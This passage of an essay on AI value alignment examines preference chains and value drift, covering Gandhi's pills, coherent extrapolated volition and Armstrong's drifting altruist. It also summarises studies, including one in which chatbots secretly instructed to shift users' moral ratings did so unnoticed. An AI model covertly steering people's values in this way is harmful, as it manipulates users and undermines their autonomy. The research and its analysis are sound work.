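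Koriyama and Liang propose a method that starts with one answer and revises it repeatedly. Each revision replaces the current answer with one drawn at random, favouring answers that people prefer to it. Over time, the share of each answer stabilises. If the preferences have no cyclic part, the result is the same as with scores. If the cyclic part is small, most of its effect appears by the second revision.

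Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce any of the eleven options, and the weight on each replacement is the odds that people prefer it to the current option. Then x₀ ends up with about 16%, and the shares fall steadily to about 3% for x₁₀. This happens because the system can jump from x₁₀ straight back to x₀.

If each revision could only keep the current option or move to a neighbour, the system would move up the chain under the same weights and spend nearly three quarters of its time at x₉ and x₁₀. Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not prevent this, because the system would never compare its latest option with the original.

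Keeping cycles also does not help if nobody has been asked to compare x₀ with x₁₀ directly. A program that learns preferences between pairs must then predict the result of that comparison, and if it extends the pattern in its data, it will predict that people prefer x₁₀.

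## Chains in which the person's own values change

The methods above use all the answers along a chain as evidence about one set of preferences. That is a mistake if the steps change what the person cares about, for example if the worker comes to like work a little more with each extra hour.

Let A ≻ᵢ B mean "after i steps, the person prefers A to B". The local preferences are then x₁ ≻₀ x₀, x₂ ≻₁ x₁, and so on to x₄₀ ≻₃₉ x₃₉. Each is held at a different stage, so transitivity cannot combine them into a preference for x₄₀ over x₀. The person approves each step when they reach it, but at the start they may still prefer x₀ to x₄₀, and their preferences at every stage can fit an ordinary utility function. The problem is to decide which stage's preferences an AI should act on.

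### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million, because he doesn't want people to die. But suppose someone instead offers him $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then receives the same offer again.

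On reflection, the original Gandhi might want to take five pills and stop at 95%. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is at 95% and cares a little less about pacifism, so he would be content to drop to 90%. If he is comfortable at every level with dropping another five points, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

A simple utility function produces this result. Suppose each Gandhi values an outcome at 10k − k², where k is the number of pills he must still take to reach it. If he has already passed it, k is negative.

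| Who judges | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi at 100% | 0 | 25 | 0 | −75 |
| Gandhi at 95% | −75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Gandhi at 90% | −200 | −75 | 0 | 25 |

Each row is a consistent ranking in which Gandhi's favourite outcome is five percentage points below his current level of reluctance. After one pill, that favourite moves from 95% to 94%. The original Gandhi would value having no reluctance left at 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000. If he foresees where the pills will lead, he should refuse even the first, giving up an almost free million dollars.

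Alexander suggests that Gandhi should instead fix a stopping point before he starts. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Gandhi at 95% would still like to continue, but he would now lose more than he gained by taking the sixth pill, so he stops, and the original Gandhi gets the outcome he likes best.

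A stopping point works better if it stands out from the points around it. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening and planning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worthwhile. But no later time is as natural a limit, so he can tell himself that the real choice is between stopping now and probably playing all night.

The oath protects Gandhi less well than the friend does, because Gandhi at 95% may want to swear a new oath to stop at 90%, and he trusts his present values as much as the original Gandhi trusted his. Quinn's self-torturer had to stick to a plan despite a passing preference, but Gandhi would have to stick to one that serves values he has partly lost. He needs a penalty that he cannot cancel and will still care about after the fifth pill.

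### Acting on what people would want

An AI could create a similar chain without changing anyone, by predicting how a person's values would develop and acting on that prediction. The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on the wishes that agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the proposal is only for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

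Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would not help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known this. Fred has also decided to kill Steve, whom he hates, but he hopes to become a person without hatred. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

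These two predictions differ in what Yudkowsky calls distance, which depends on how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the present person. Fred would readily agree about the box, but might need a long argument about Steve. Some wishes might be too distant for him to understand at all. Yudkowsky provisionally suggests that distant future selves should have more power to forbid than to command. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can understand, an AI might protect existing cheesecakes, but should not make people fill their lives with them.

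### From altruism to a world without life

The wish to be a better person can start a chain of its own, because the better person may want to change further. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines seven versions of himself:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and more altruistic towards animals.
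3. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to put humans above animals, so he extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 reasons that anything can be beautiful to the right observer, and makes himself value everything.
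7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claims only that his values could drift like this, not that they would. He doesn't consider Armstrong 7's values more acceptable because they developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. Now that he knows where the path leads, he wants to change it. He judges the path by its end rather than step by step, a contrast he elsewhere describes as integral versus differential reasoning.

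The individual steps are not very convincing. Armstrong 4 and Armstrong 5 abandon a distinction because its boundary is vague, which is like concluding that everyone in a line is tall because "tall" has no sharp cutoff. Someone who knew more and thought faster might not make that mistake. Lukas Gloor argues in a comment that if an AI produced this sequence, the bad reasoning at each step, rather than the strange conclusion, would show that something had gone wrong. When another reader questions the last step, Armstrong replies that people can substitute their own example of drift.

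In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky imagines someone showing the sequence to an AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. One reader chose the first step, arguing that "more altruism" is too vague a wish to preserve a person's other values. Another chose the last, as the only step that is plainly wrong.

Armstrong suggests examining the whole extrapolation process instead. If it led from trillions of different starting values to only a few endpoints, the result would depend more on the process than on the person. Another commenter replies that a good process might also have few endpoints, because there may be far fewer satisfactory sets of values than possible ones.

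### Safeguards that may also block growth

The same discussion produced four safeguards against such drift, but any of them might also prevent a change for the better. One commenter gives the example of a profoundly racist person who would stop being racist if they had more information and fewer biases, but who would reject that version of themselves today.

To give the original person a veto, the AI would predict all the later changes that would follow from updating its view of that person's values. If the person as they are now would object to the result, the AI would not make even the first update. Armstrong 1 could therefore avoid becoming Armstrong 7, but the racist could also avoid becoming the better self.

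Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people in 1800. The abolition of slavery would have horrified many of them. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He still considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today.

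A veto does less harm if the person must first hear the reasons for the change. Gloor thinks Armstrong 1 should not get a vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments for them. A racist whose contempt is based on false beliefs might then withdraw the objection.

Another commenter proposes a simulated debate between the first and last versions of the person. The AI would adopt the last version's values only if the first version were persuaded. If the first version accepted the arguments for version 4 but rejected those for version 7, the AI would stop at the point where the arguments no longer persuaded. Other readers ask what would prevent the last version from winning by hypnosis or manipulation. The proposer would forbid any method that the other side would consider unfair if it knew all the facts. But one reader points out that working out which facts are morally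 relevant is a large part of the original problem.

That reader also considers letting the two versions exchange only written if-then statements with probabilities attached. This would make manipulation harder, but might persuade few racists. The commenter who proposed the debate accepts that some racists would stay unconvinced, and that the AI would then have to treat their racism as what they want.

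The commenter who raised the problem of the racist suggests allowing at most two or three steps between a person's present values and the ones the AI acts on. This cap does not depend on the person's consent, so the racist could improve a little, but might need many more steps to stop being racist. The cap does not reliably stop bad changes either. Two steps from Armstrong 1 lead to Armstrong 3, a perfect altruist towards humans, and a third leads to someone who values all sentient creatures equally. If each step were half as large, the same cap would allow only half the change.

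The proposal also lets the extrapolated person raise or lower the cap later. This reintroduces Gandhi's problem, because someone whose values have already changed would decide how much more those values may change.

The remaining safeguard is to adjust higher and lower desires together. Armstrong's wish to be more altruistic is a higher desire, since it concerns what he should care about, while his ordinary affection for particular people is a lower one. The commenter Larks notes that extrapolation changes the lower desires to fit the higher ones. If both can change until they agree, the person's desires should need to change less overall. Armstrong could weaken his wish to be more altruistic when he saw that it required equal concern for rocks.

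But suppose the racist also wishes to treat everyone fairly. That wish conflicts with contempt for some people, and the racist could remove the conflict by deciding that fairness applies only to their own group. Similarly, Fred could give up his hope of living without hatred and keep his plan to kill Steve. If the AI prefers the smallest overall change, it may preserve the worse desire when that desire is more deeply rooted.

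### Changes that an AI causes

Conversations with an AI can change a person's values, whereas the AI in Armstrong's example only predicts how someone would change. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of events such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each participant then discussed four events with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot.

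On a nine-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when a chatbot argued for stricter standards, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when another argued for leniency. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

The experiment was small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, so the shift might have happened without the chatbot. The stable ratings in the neutral condition do not rule this out, because they started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, whereas a gradual chain could arise without anyone trying to persuade.

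*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) provides better evidence of a gradual change. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Those whose conversations turned personal became more inclined to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with a human. In two other experiments, people said whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI about an emotional experience, but were randomly assigned to one. Talking to the AI made them more willing to choose an AI the next time, even if they had originally wanted a human.

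*Tailored to you* (2026) likewise found that people felt closer to a chatbot with each session and told it more about themselves, though the study could not show whether one caused the other. These results fit a chain in which each conversation makes the next more attractive. They do not show that the participants would have objected if they had foreseen the outcome at the start, and some may have learned that the AI was more helpful than they expected.

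Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They counted cases in which a user might form false beliefs, make value judgements not authentically their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they warn that small effects can compound.

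Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more often than of conversations in general. But some users who sent messages the AI had written later regretted it and felt the words weren't their own. A system that learns from approval given at the time would miss this regret.

### Which changes should count

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often in difficult cases. Some also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues want an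 AI to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow changes that come from working out what matters, but they conclude that choices alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Sharma and colleagues test whether a judgement is authentic to the person's own values. This works when someone sends a message they would never have written, but it needs settled values to compare the judgement with. When Gandhi at 90% accepts another pill, he acts on the values he has now, which differ from the ones he started with.

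In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose several limits on how an AI may change people. One is that the person must be satisfied with what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. The reformed racist would pass this test, but Gandhi might too after a hundred pills. Another limit allows the AI to correct the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences but not to make them less accurate. This would help against racism based on falsehoods but would not protect Gandhi, because the pills need not give him any false beliefs.

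Kanwal and Tran also limit how far an AI may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Their formula measures the total distance from the baseline at each moment. If an AI moved someone 0.1 units further from the baseline each week, a cap of 0.5 would stop the drift after five weeks, while a limit only on the change from one week to the next could allow it forever. They also cap the sum of these distances over time, which after five weeks would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5.

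This solves the problem of counting steps, since cutting the change into smaller pieces does not affect the distance. But the limits apply to good and bad changes alike. Kanwal and Tran admit that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter test from Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in question. The racist and the reformed self would disagree about the reform, so the AI would have to leave the racist alone. Kanwal and Tran expect that an AI following this rule would do nothing in many real cases. Some people would welcome restraint. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because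 they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias.

An AI can also influence a person's values merely by keeping to their old ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a user whose values V adapt to changing circumstances, and an assistant with an estimate M of those values. At each step, the assistant moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V, while its advice pulls V a fraction α of the way towards M. V also moves a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that would suit the new circumstances.

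If E moves steadily by v per step, and we leave out other people and random changes, the user eventually trails E by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 increases this to 0.5. The values that suit the circumstances need not be morally better, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that people may sometimes have a duty to resist social change. But the model shows how an assistant loyal to someone's past values can slow their growth without vetoing anything.

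An assistant that updated its estimate ten times as fast, with λ = 0.5, would reduce the gap to 0.14. It would also be quicker to treat any change in the user as what the user wants, including a change it had caused.

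## Which judgement should count as the person's preference

A person's answers can conflict even while their values stay the same. If the worker prefers each longer week to the one before but also prefers 40 hours to 80, an AI that assumes transitivity cannot accept all of those answers. In *Integral versus differential ethics*, Armstrong describes two ways to choose. Differential reasoning means trusting the steps and accepting the conclusion they lead to, while integral reasoning means trusting the direct judgement and inferring that some step is wrong. The names come from calculus, where a differential is a tiny change and an integral adds the changes up.

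Armstrong's main example is the Repugnant Conclusion. A differential reasoner accepts it because adding happy people and sharing happiness more equally both seem harmless. An integral reasoner rejects one of those steps because the conclusion is unacceptable. Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning in this case, and suspects that philosophers overuse differential reasoning because taking ideas apart is easy. In his parody, someone who analyses "human life" this way ends up defining it as energy crossing the membrane of a brain cell, which is precise but leaves out everything people value about it.

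In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, Armstrong admits that integral reasoning doesn't identify the faulty step, and that the step it rejects is "a relatively arbitrary barrier" that stops the process. He nevertheless thinks integral reasoning may suit AI. Designers could let a system refine a person's values by local criteria, such as making them more consistent, but add overall criteria that take precedence if the process goes too far. For example, an overall criterion could rule out any result in which nobody is left alive, whichever step led there. Armstrong concedes that such criteria are less elegant and harder to justify.

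A critic in the comments replies that a conflict between the steps and the direct judgement shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Both could be wrong, so correcting one to match the other may just spread the mistake. The critic would put a number on each step and look for the miscalculation. Another commenter answers that the numbers express values, so choosing them already means deciding which values to keep.

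This disagreement matters for an AI. If there is a fact about what the worker would conclude after careful thought, the conflict is a measurement problem, and better questions should help. Otherwise, any consistent ranking is partly a decision that someone has to make.

The usual method in philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which means revising particular judgements and general principles in light of each other until they fit together. Alice was doing this when she compared her prices for different settings of the dial. One commenter notes that if N premises lead to an unwelcome conclusion, and a person gives up exactly one of the premises or their denial of the conclusion, they will accept the conclusion only one time in N + 1, other things being equal. With ten steps and transitivity, that is one time in twelve, though other things are rarely equal.

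### Torture and dust specks

Yudkowsky offers a famous defence of following the steps. He asks whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye, with no further effects. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with more than seven trillion threes. Many people find it obvious that the torture is worse, but Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse.

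*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives a version with hot water. One person being boiled in water at 200 degrees is terrible, but a hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees seems worse, and ten thousand at 199.98 degrees worse still. After 9,000 such steps, 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people are in uncomfortably warm water at 110 degrees. By transitivity, their discomfort is worse than the boiling.

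There is reason to distrust the direct judgement, which goes the other way. People show scope insensitivity, meaning their reactions barely change when the number of people or things affected changes greatly. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky cites research in which people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and the same amount to save 50,000 lives as 5,000. In another study, people gave far more to help one sick child than to help a group of eight that included the child, although the total cost of treatment was the same. If people's reactions don't reflect the difference between one child and eight, their reaction to 3^^^3 specks is poor evidence of how bad the specks would be.

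Yudkowsky sees a role for intuition, and says that someone without any would be a rock rather than an ideal philosopher. But he thinks people should correct their first impressions with more reflective intuitions, such as the thought that one life counts for as much as another no matter how many people are already alive.

The experiments show that people give numbers too little weight, but not that the specks would outweigh the torture if people gave numbers the right weight. Someone who offers the same sum for 5,000 lives as for 50,000 will usually admit the mistake when they see both figures, whereas many people still refuse to choose the torture after hearing how large 3^^^3 is. The late steps also involve enormous numbers, as they do in Rachels's series of pains.

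Bentham's Bulldog therefore adds an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer that does not use a series of milder and milder pains. Preventing everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe seems better than a one-in-N chance of preventing one torture, if N is large enough. Suppose N distant galaxies each face this choice, and what happens in one does not affect the value of the choice in another. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it seems better to do so in all of them. Taking the chance in every galaxy instead would prevent one torture on average, so enough stubbed toes are worse than a torture.

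This argument also moves from many local judgements to a judgement about the whole. One chance in N is negligible, but N such chances together give about a 63% probability of preventing at least one torture. An integral reasoner can reply that a difference negligible in each galaxy isn't negligible across all of them together, just as the worker might say about lost hours.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that general principles deserve more trust than judgements about single cases. If intuitions are right 90% of the time, even a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is weak evidence against it. This is a fair point about errors scattered across cases. But if the principle "slightly milder pain for many more people is worse" fails for one particular kind of case, a conflict at the end of a long chain may be the first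 sign of that failure.

### When the late steps are a different trade

The strongest argument against following the steps is that they may not all involve the same kind of trade-off. *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* starts with a choice between Alice living happily for 80 years, and Alice and Bob both living happily for 79. The second seems better, because Alice loses only one year while Bob gains 79. Three people living for 78 years each seems better still, and the series can continue until everyone's life is very short.

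Every step has the same description, in which each person gives up one year so that another can live. But the terms change along the way:

| Change | Years given up by the others | Years gained by the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 person to 2 | 1 | 79 |
| From 40 people to 41 | 40 | 40 |
| From 79 people to 80 | 79 | 1 |

In the last of these steps, 79 people each give up one of their two remaining years so that someone else can live for a year. A person who approves of the first step for Bob's sake has no reason to approve of this one.

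Adding more newcomers at each step, so that the total number of years always rises, can repair the argument, but one commenter's objection still applies. The commenter argues that the early steps resemble situations human morality developed to handle, such as rescuing a stranger or making a sacrifice for a relative. The late steps lead to lives of a minute or less, which are unlike anything anyone has faced. People may keep giving the same answer out of habit when they no longer have a reliable judgement to report.

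Another commenter replies that there must then be a last step that counts, followed by an almost identical one that doesn't. The first commenter accepts this as an ordinary case of vagueness. The original poster remains unconvinced, because each step still seems like an improvement. So unfamiliarity is a reason to trust the late answers less, but it does not show that they are wrong.

In a comment on the dust-speck argument, a reader claims that biology shows where the change occurs. On this account, a speck triggers nerve fibres for light touch, while torture triggers different fibres for pain, so no number of touches adds up to agony. This may explain why a speck feels different in kind from torture, but it helps less with the hot water, where thousands of the steps compare one painful temperature with another. It also concerns what adds up within one nervous system, whereas the question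 is how to compare harms to different people.

How much these arguments matter depends on the chain. In the dust-speck case, both the late steps and the direct judgement concern situations far outside experience. The worker's numbers are ordinary, so scope insensitivity gives little reason to doubt the direct judgement. But the worker has less free time left at each step, while each extra hour still pays $50. If the worker sleeps eight hours a night, a 40-hour week leaves 72 waking hours free. The first extra hour takes one of those 72, and the last takes one of the remaining 33.

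### What ten confident answers are worth

Suppose the employer offers the extra work in blocks of four hours, so that ten steps lead from 40 hours to 80. An observer is 95% confident in each local preference and 90% confident in the direct judgement. Assume that transitivity holds, that the worker is not indifferent between the two ends, and that if any step is wrong, the chain gives no information about which end the worker prefers.

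If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Before the observer considers transitivity, the possibilities are:

| | Direct judgement right | Direct judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps right | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| At least one step wrong | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Transitivity rules out the top left cell, because the steps and the direct judgement cannot all be right. The probabilities in the other three cells add up to 0.46, and the cells where the direct judgement is wrong account for 0.10 of that total. So the probability that the worker really prefers 80 hours to 40 is 0.10/0.46, or about 22%.

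More generally, if s is the chance that all the steps are right and d is the chance that the direct judgement is right, the probability of the stepwise conclusion is

(1 − d)/(1 − sd).

Now suppose that the ten steps are either all right or all wrong, because the worker uses the same method for each and the method is either sound or not. Then s is 95% instead of 60%, and the probability of the stepwise conclusion rises to about 69%, even though the observer trusts each separate answer as much as before.

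The number of steps matters only if their errors are at least partly separate:

| Number of steps | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 10 | 22% | 69% |
| 40 | 11% | 69% |

If the problem is a vague line that must fall at exactly one of several places, as in the earlier example of the worker's life outside work, the steps are even less reliable together than they would be with independent errors. If at most one of the ten steps can fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing, s is 50%. The probability of the stepwise conclusion is then about 18%.

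If the ten steps share a cause of error, they are more likely to all be right than if their errors were independent. But evidence that the cause is present lowers the observer's trust in all ten at once. Suppose the worker's answers to other questions suggest that they overlook small losses of time, and the observer's trust in the worker's method falls from 95% to 60%. The probability of the stepwise conclusion then drops from 69% to 22%, as much as it would if the shared method were replaced with ten independent chances of error.

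The observer should therefore put more effort into finding out how the worker reaches the answers than into counting them. The observer should also find out how the worker reaches the direct judgement. If scope insensitivity reduced the observer's trust in that judgement from 90% to 50%, ten steps with independent errors would make the stepwise conclusion about 71% likely.

In the hot-water case, people accept a general rule, as Temkin's audiences do, rather than making 9,000 separate judgements, so their judgements about the steps are largely right or wrong together. The calculation should then use the probability that the rule holds at every temperature, which may be lower than their confidence in a typical step.

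### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong has also proposed a way to combine conflicting judgements without deciding in advance whether to trust the steps or the end. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in only one respect, as when someone wishes they were rich rather than poor. Each has a weight that represents how strongly the person holds it.

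An AI would discover many of these preferences through one-step hypotheticals. These are short questions about situations not far from the person's experience, asked without a long story that might change their mind. "Would you rather work 80 hours than 40?" is an example, unless it follows a persuasive lecture on the rewards of hard work.

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the scheme to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube on the floor, and a cube on the floor to one on the conveyor belt. When asked to compare the right bin with the belt, it combines these two answers. A person might do the same. If the worker compared 40 hours with 80 by adding up the steps, the answer would not be separate evidence about those two options.

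The robot also has preferences about its preferences, or meta-preferences, which raise or lower the weights of the others. For example, it wants to treat cubes and eggs alike, and it wants only preferences that involve the bins to count. The second wish removes its weak preferences about the conveyor belt. It can also have preferences about the method, such as wanting it to give less weight to answers that vary with the wording of the question.

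The AI then looks for the utility function that fits best, by minimising

Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − Δᵢ)².

Here wᵢ is the weight of a preference, and Δᵢ is how much higher the utility function scores the preferred option. Suppose each of the worker's ten steps has a weight of 1 and the direct judgement has a weight of 0.8. The best fit makes each longer week 0.04 better than the one before, so 80 hours ranks highest. Now suppose the worker also wishes not to be swayed by small differences, which reduces the weight of each step to 0.7. The best fit then makes each longer week about 0.017 worse than the one before, so 40 hours ranks highest.

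So the worker's own view of how to form preferences can settle the conflict, which seems better than leaving it to the number of questions. But the result can be fragile, since in this example a modest change in weights that nobody can measure precisely reverses the whole ranking.

A deeper objection, from a commenter on the scheme, is that people are not built around a utility function, so the one the AI constructs exists only in its model of the person. On this view, once designers have chosen a model and a method, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong accepts this and says it is why he speaks of constructing a utility function rather than learning one.

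An observer can still test whether the utility function predicts answers the person has not yet given, whether the person accepts it after seeing which of their judgements it overrides, and whether small changes to the method reverse the result. Armstrong also wants people to check that the finished function would not lead to disaster, an integral criterion of the kind he recommended for AI.

Asking people questions can also introduce errors. Another commenter points out that people struggle to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not be aware of this difficulty. If so, a system that relies only on their answers will build scope insensitivity into its account of their values. The commenter would like the system to learn about such difficulties from other evidence.

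### The reasons behind the answers

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to treating preferences as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values that a ranking leaves out. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several values, such as income and friendship, then weighs those values against each other as far as they can, and finally decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked, because people cannot always say how much of one value makes up for a loss of another.

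When the worker's answers conflict, an AI can therefore ask the reasons for each. Suppose the worker explains each step by saying that $200 is useful and four hours are not much, but explains the direct judgement by saying that an 80-hour week would mean never seeing their children. The direct judgement then rests on a value that the worker didn't mention when explaining the steps. If the worker had instead refused 80 hours because they wrongly thought the overtime was unpaid, their judgements about the steps would deserve more trust.

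The reasons people give for their judgements are not conclusive evidence, since people can invent them afterwards. But they are a different kind of evidence from more judgements of the same sort, and can help show whether the judgements at each step share a cause of error.

The paper still considers learned scores suitable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other. For an assistant that helps someone over many years, it proposes standards that suit the assistant's role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. The question would then be what a good assistant should do for someone whose preferences conflict. That is a sensible question, but the proposal does not answer it for the worker, and it may give other people a say in what counts as good help.

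A later review suggests that alignment researchers had mostly not taken up such alternatives. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They warn that relying on preferences can reduce complex ideas that depend on culture to choices between two options.

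The reviewed papers date from 2016 to 2024 and each cite at least one of four influential works on learning from human feedback, so the selection probably favours research based on preferences. The review also doesn't test whether another approach would handle a conflict like the worker's better. But Smart and colleagues raise a relevant concern about the growing use of language models in place of human judges. When a model answers a comparison that nobody has made, the developers can't learn from it whether the worker would stand by that answer.

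### Five rules for one chain

Suppose an AI assistant negotiates the worker's contracts, and the employer offers ten blocks of four hours at $200 each. The worker accepts every block when asked about it separately, but prefers 40 hours to 80. The assistant could follow any of five rules:

| Rule | Week the worker ends up with |
|---|---|
| Follow the steps | 80 hours |
| Follow the direct judgement | 40 hours |
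| Ask with new comparisons | Depends on the answers |
| Stay uncertain between rankings | 60 or 80 hours in the example below |
| Decline to act far along the chain | 56 hours, if that is the limit |

If the assistant follows the steps, it respects every answer about the next block and avoids telling the worker that they are confused. This would be the right policy if the direct judgement were a prejudice against a large number. However, the worker ends up with a week they have said is worse than the one they started with. The rule also gives power to whoever arranges the offers, because an employer who could not persuade the worker to accept 80 hours at once could get them to accept by offering the hours in blocks.

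Following the direct judgement protects the worker from this. But that judgement ranks only two weeks and leaves the nine in between unranked. If the assistant keeps the worker at 40 hours, the worker may miss a 52-hour week that they would prefer even on reflection. To allow 52 but not 80, the assistant would have to reject some later step, and it can't determine which one from the direct judgement. In a case like the dust specks, the rule also preserves any errors people make about large numbers.

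The assistant could instead ask for new comparisons, such as 40 hours against 52, or each week against a distant baseline. A reliable, independent answer can be very informative. Suppose all ten steps share one possible cause of error, so that the probability of the stepwise conclusion is 69%. The worker then compares 40 hours with 80 again, and this answer is independent of the first and also 90% reliable. The probability falls to about 20% if the worker prefers 40 again, and rises to about 95% if the worker prefers 80.

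Repeating the question a minute later would not provide such evidence, because the worker would probably repeat any mistake. A trial month at 80 hours might, but it would take a month and could change what the worker wants. Asking also takes time and attention, the choice of pairs can affect the ranking, and questions can create new preferences. Some people will hear all the arguments and still give conflicting answers.

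An assistant that stays uncertain keeps more than one ranking and chooses the week with the highest expected value. Suppose it considers two. One adds up the steps. Each is worth $175 by the worker's earlier rule, which counts losing four hours at once as a loss of $25. The other prices each week directly against 40 hours by the same rule. With a 22% probability on the first ranking, the results are:

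| Week | Adding up the steps | Priced directly from 40 hours | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 56 hours | $700 | $400 | $466 |
| 60 hours | $875 | $375 | $485 |
| 80 hours | $1,750 | −$500 | −$5 |

The assistant would choose 60 hours, which neither ranking puts first. If it gave the first ranking a probability of 69%, it would choose 80. So the rule still requires a judgement about whether the steps share a cause of error, although it makes that judgement explicit.

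A more serious problem is that a ranking with larger numbers has more influence. In the table, the assistant is nearly indifferent between 40 and 80 hours, although it thinks the stepwise conclusion is probably false. In the dust-speck case, an AI that thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that the specks should be added up would choose the torture, because a millionth of 3^^^3 is still unimaginably large. To prevent this, designers would have to limit the size of the stakes in any ranking, and their choice of limit would decide such cases.

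The remaining rule is to decline to act far along the chain. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong suggests that an AI should initially treat a situation as bad if the ideas behind a person's strong preferences no longer occur together there. His example is a race of willing slaves. People object to slavery partly because slaves are unwilling, so it is unclear whether anyone should free such beings, and it seems better not to create them. Other preferences can outweigh this penalty. Similarly, if the sorting robot is cautious, it may press a button to stop strange glowing objects arriving on its belt instead of guessing which bin they belong in.

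A commenter gives a good reason for caution. A system that looks for the best option will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated. If a hundred options were equally good and the errors in their scores were random, the highest score would typically be too high by about two and a half times the usual error. Underestimating an option only means missing an opportunity. Since errors are likely to be larger far from familiar cases, the search will favour unfamiliar options. The AI researcher Plaut similarly proposes that AI agents in unfamiliar situations should ask for help or fall back on a safe action.

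The assistant might therefore accept blocks up to 56 hours and leave anything longer to the worker. This limit is not completely arbitrary, because each block up to 56 hours is an improvement in both rankings in the table, while the next block is an improvement in only one. But the agreement depends on which rankings the assistant considers. If it also priced the weeks from a baseline of 80 hours, 40 hours would rank first in that ranking and even the first block would be a change for the worse.

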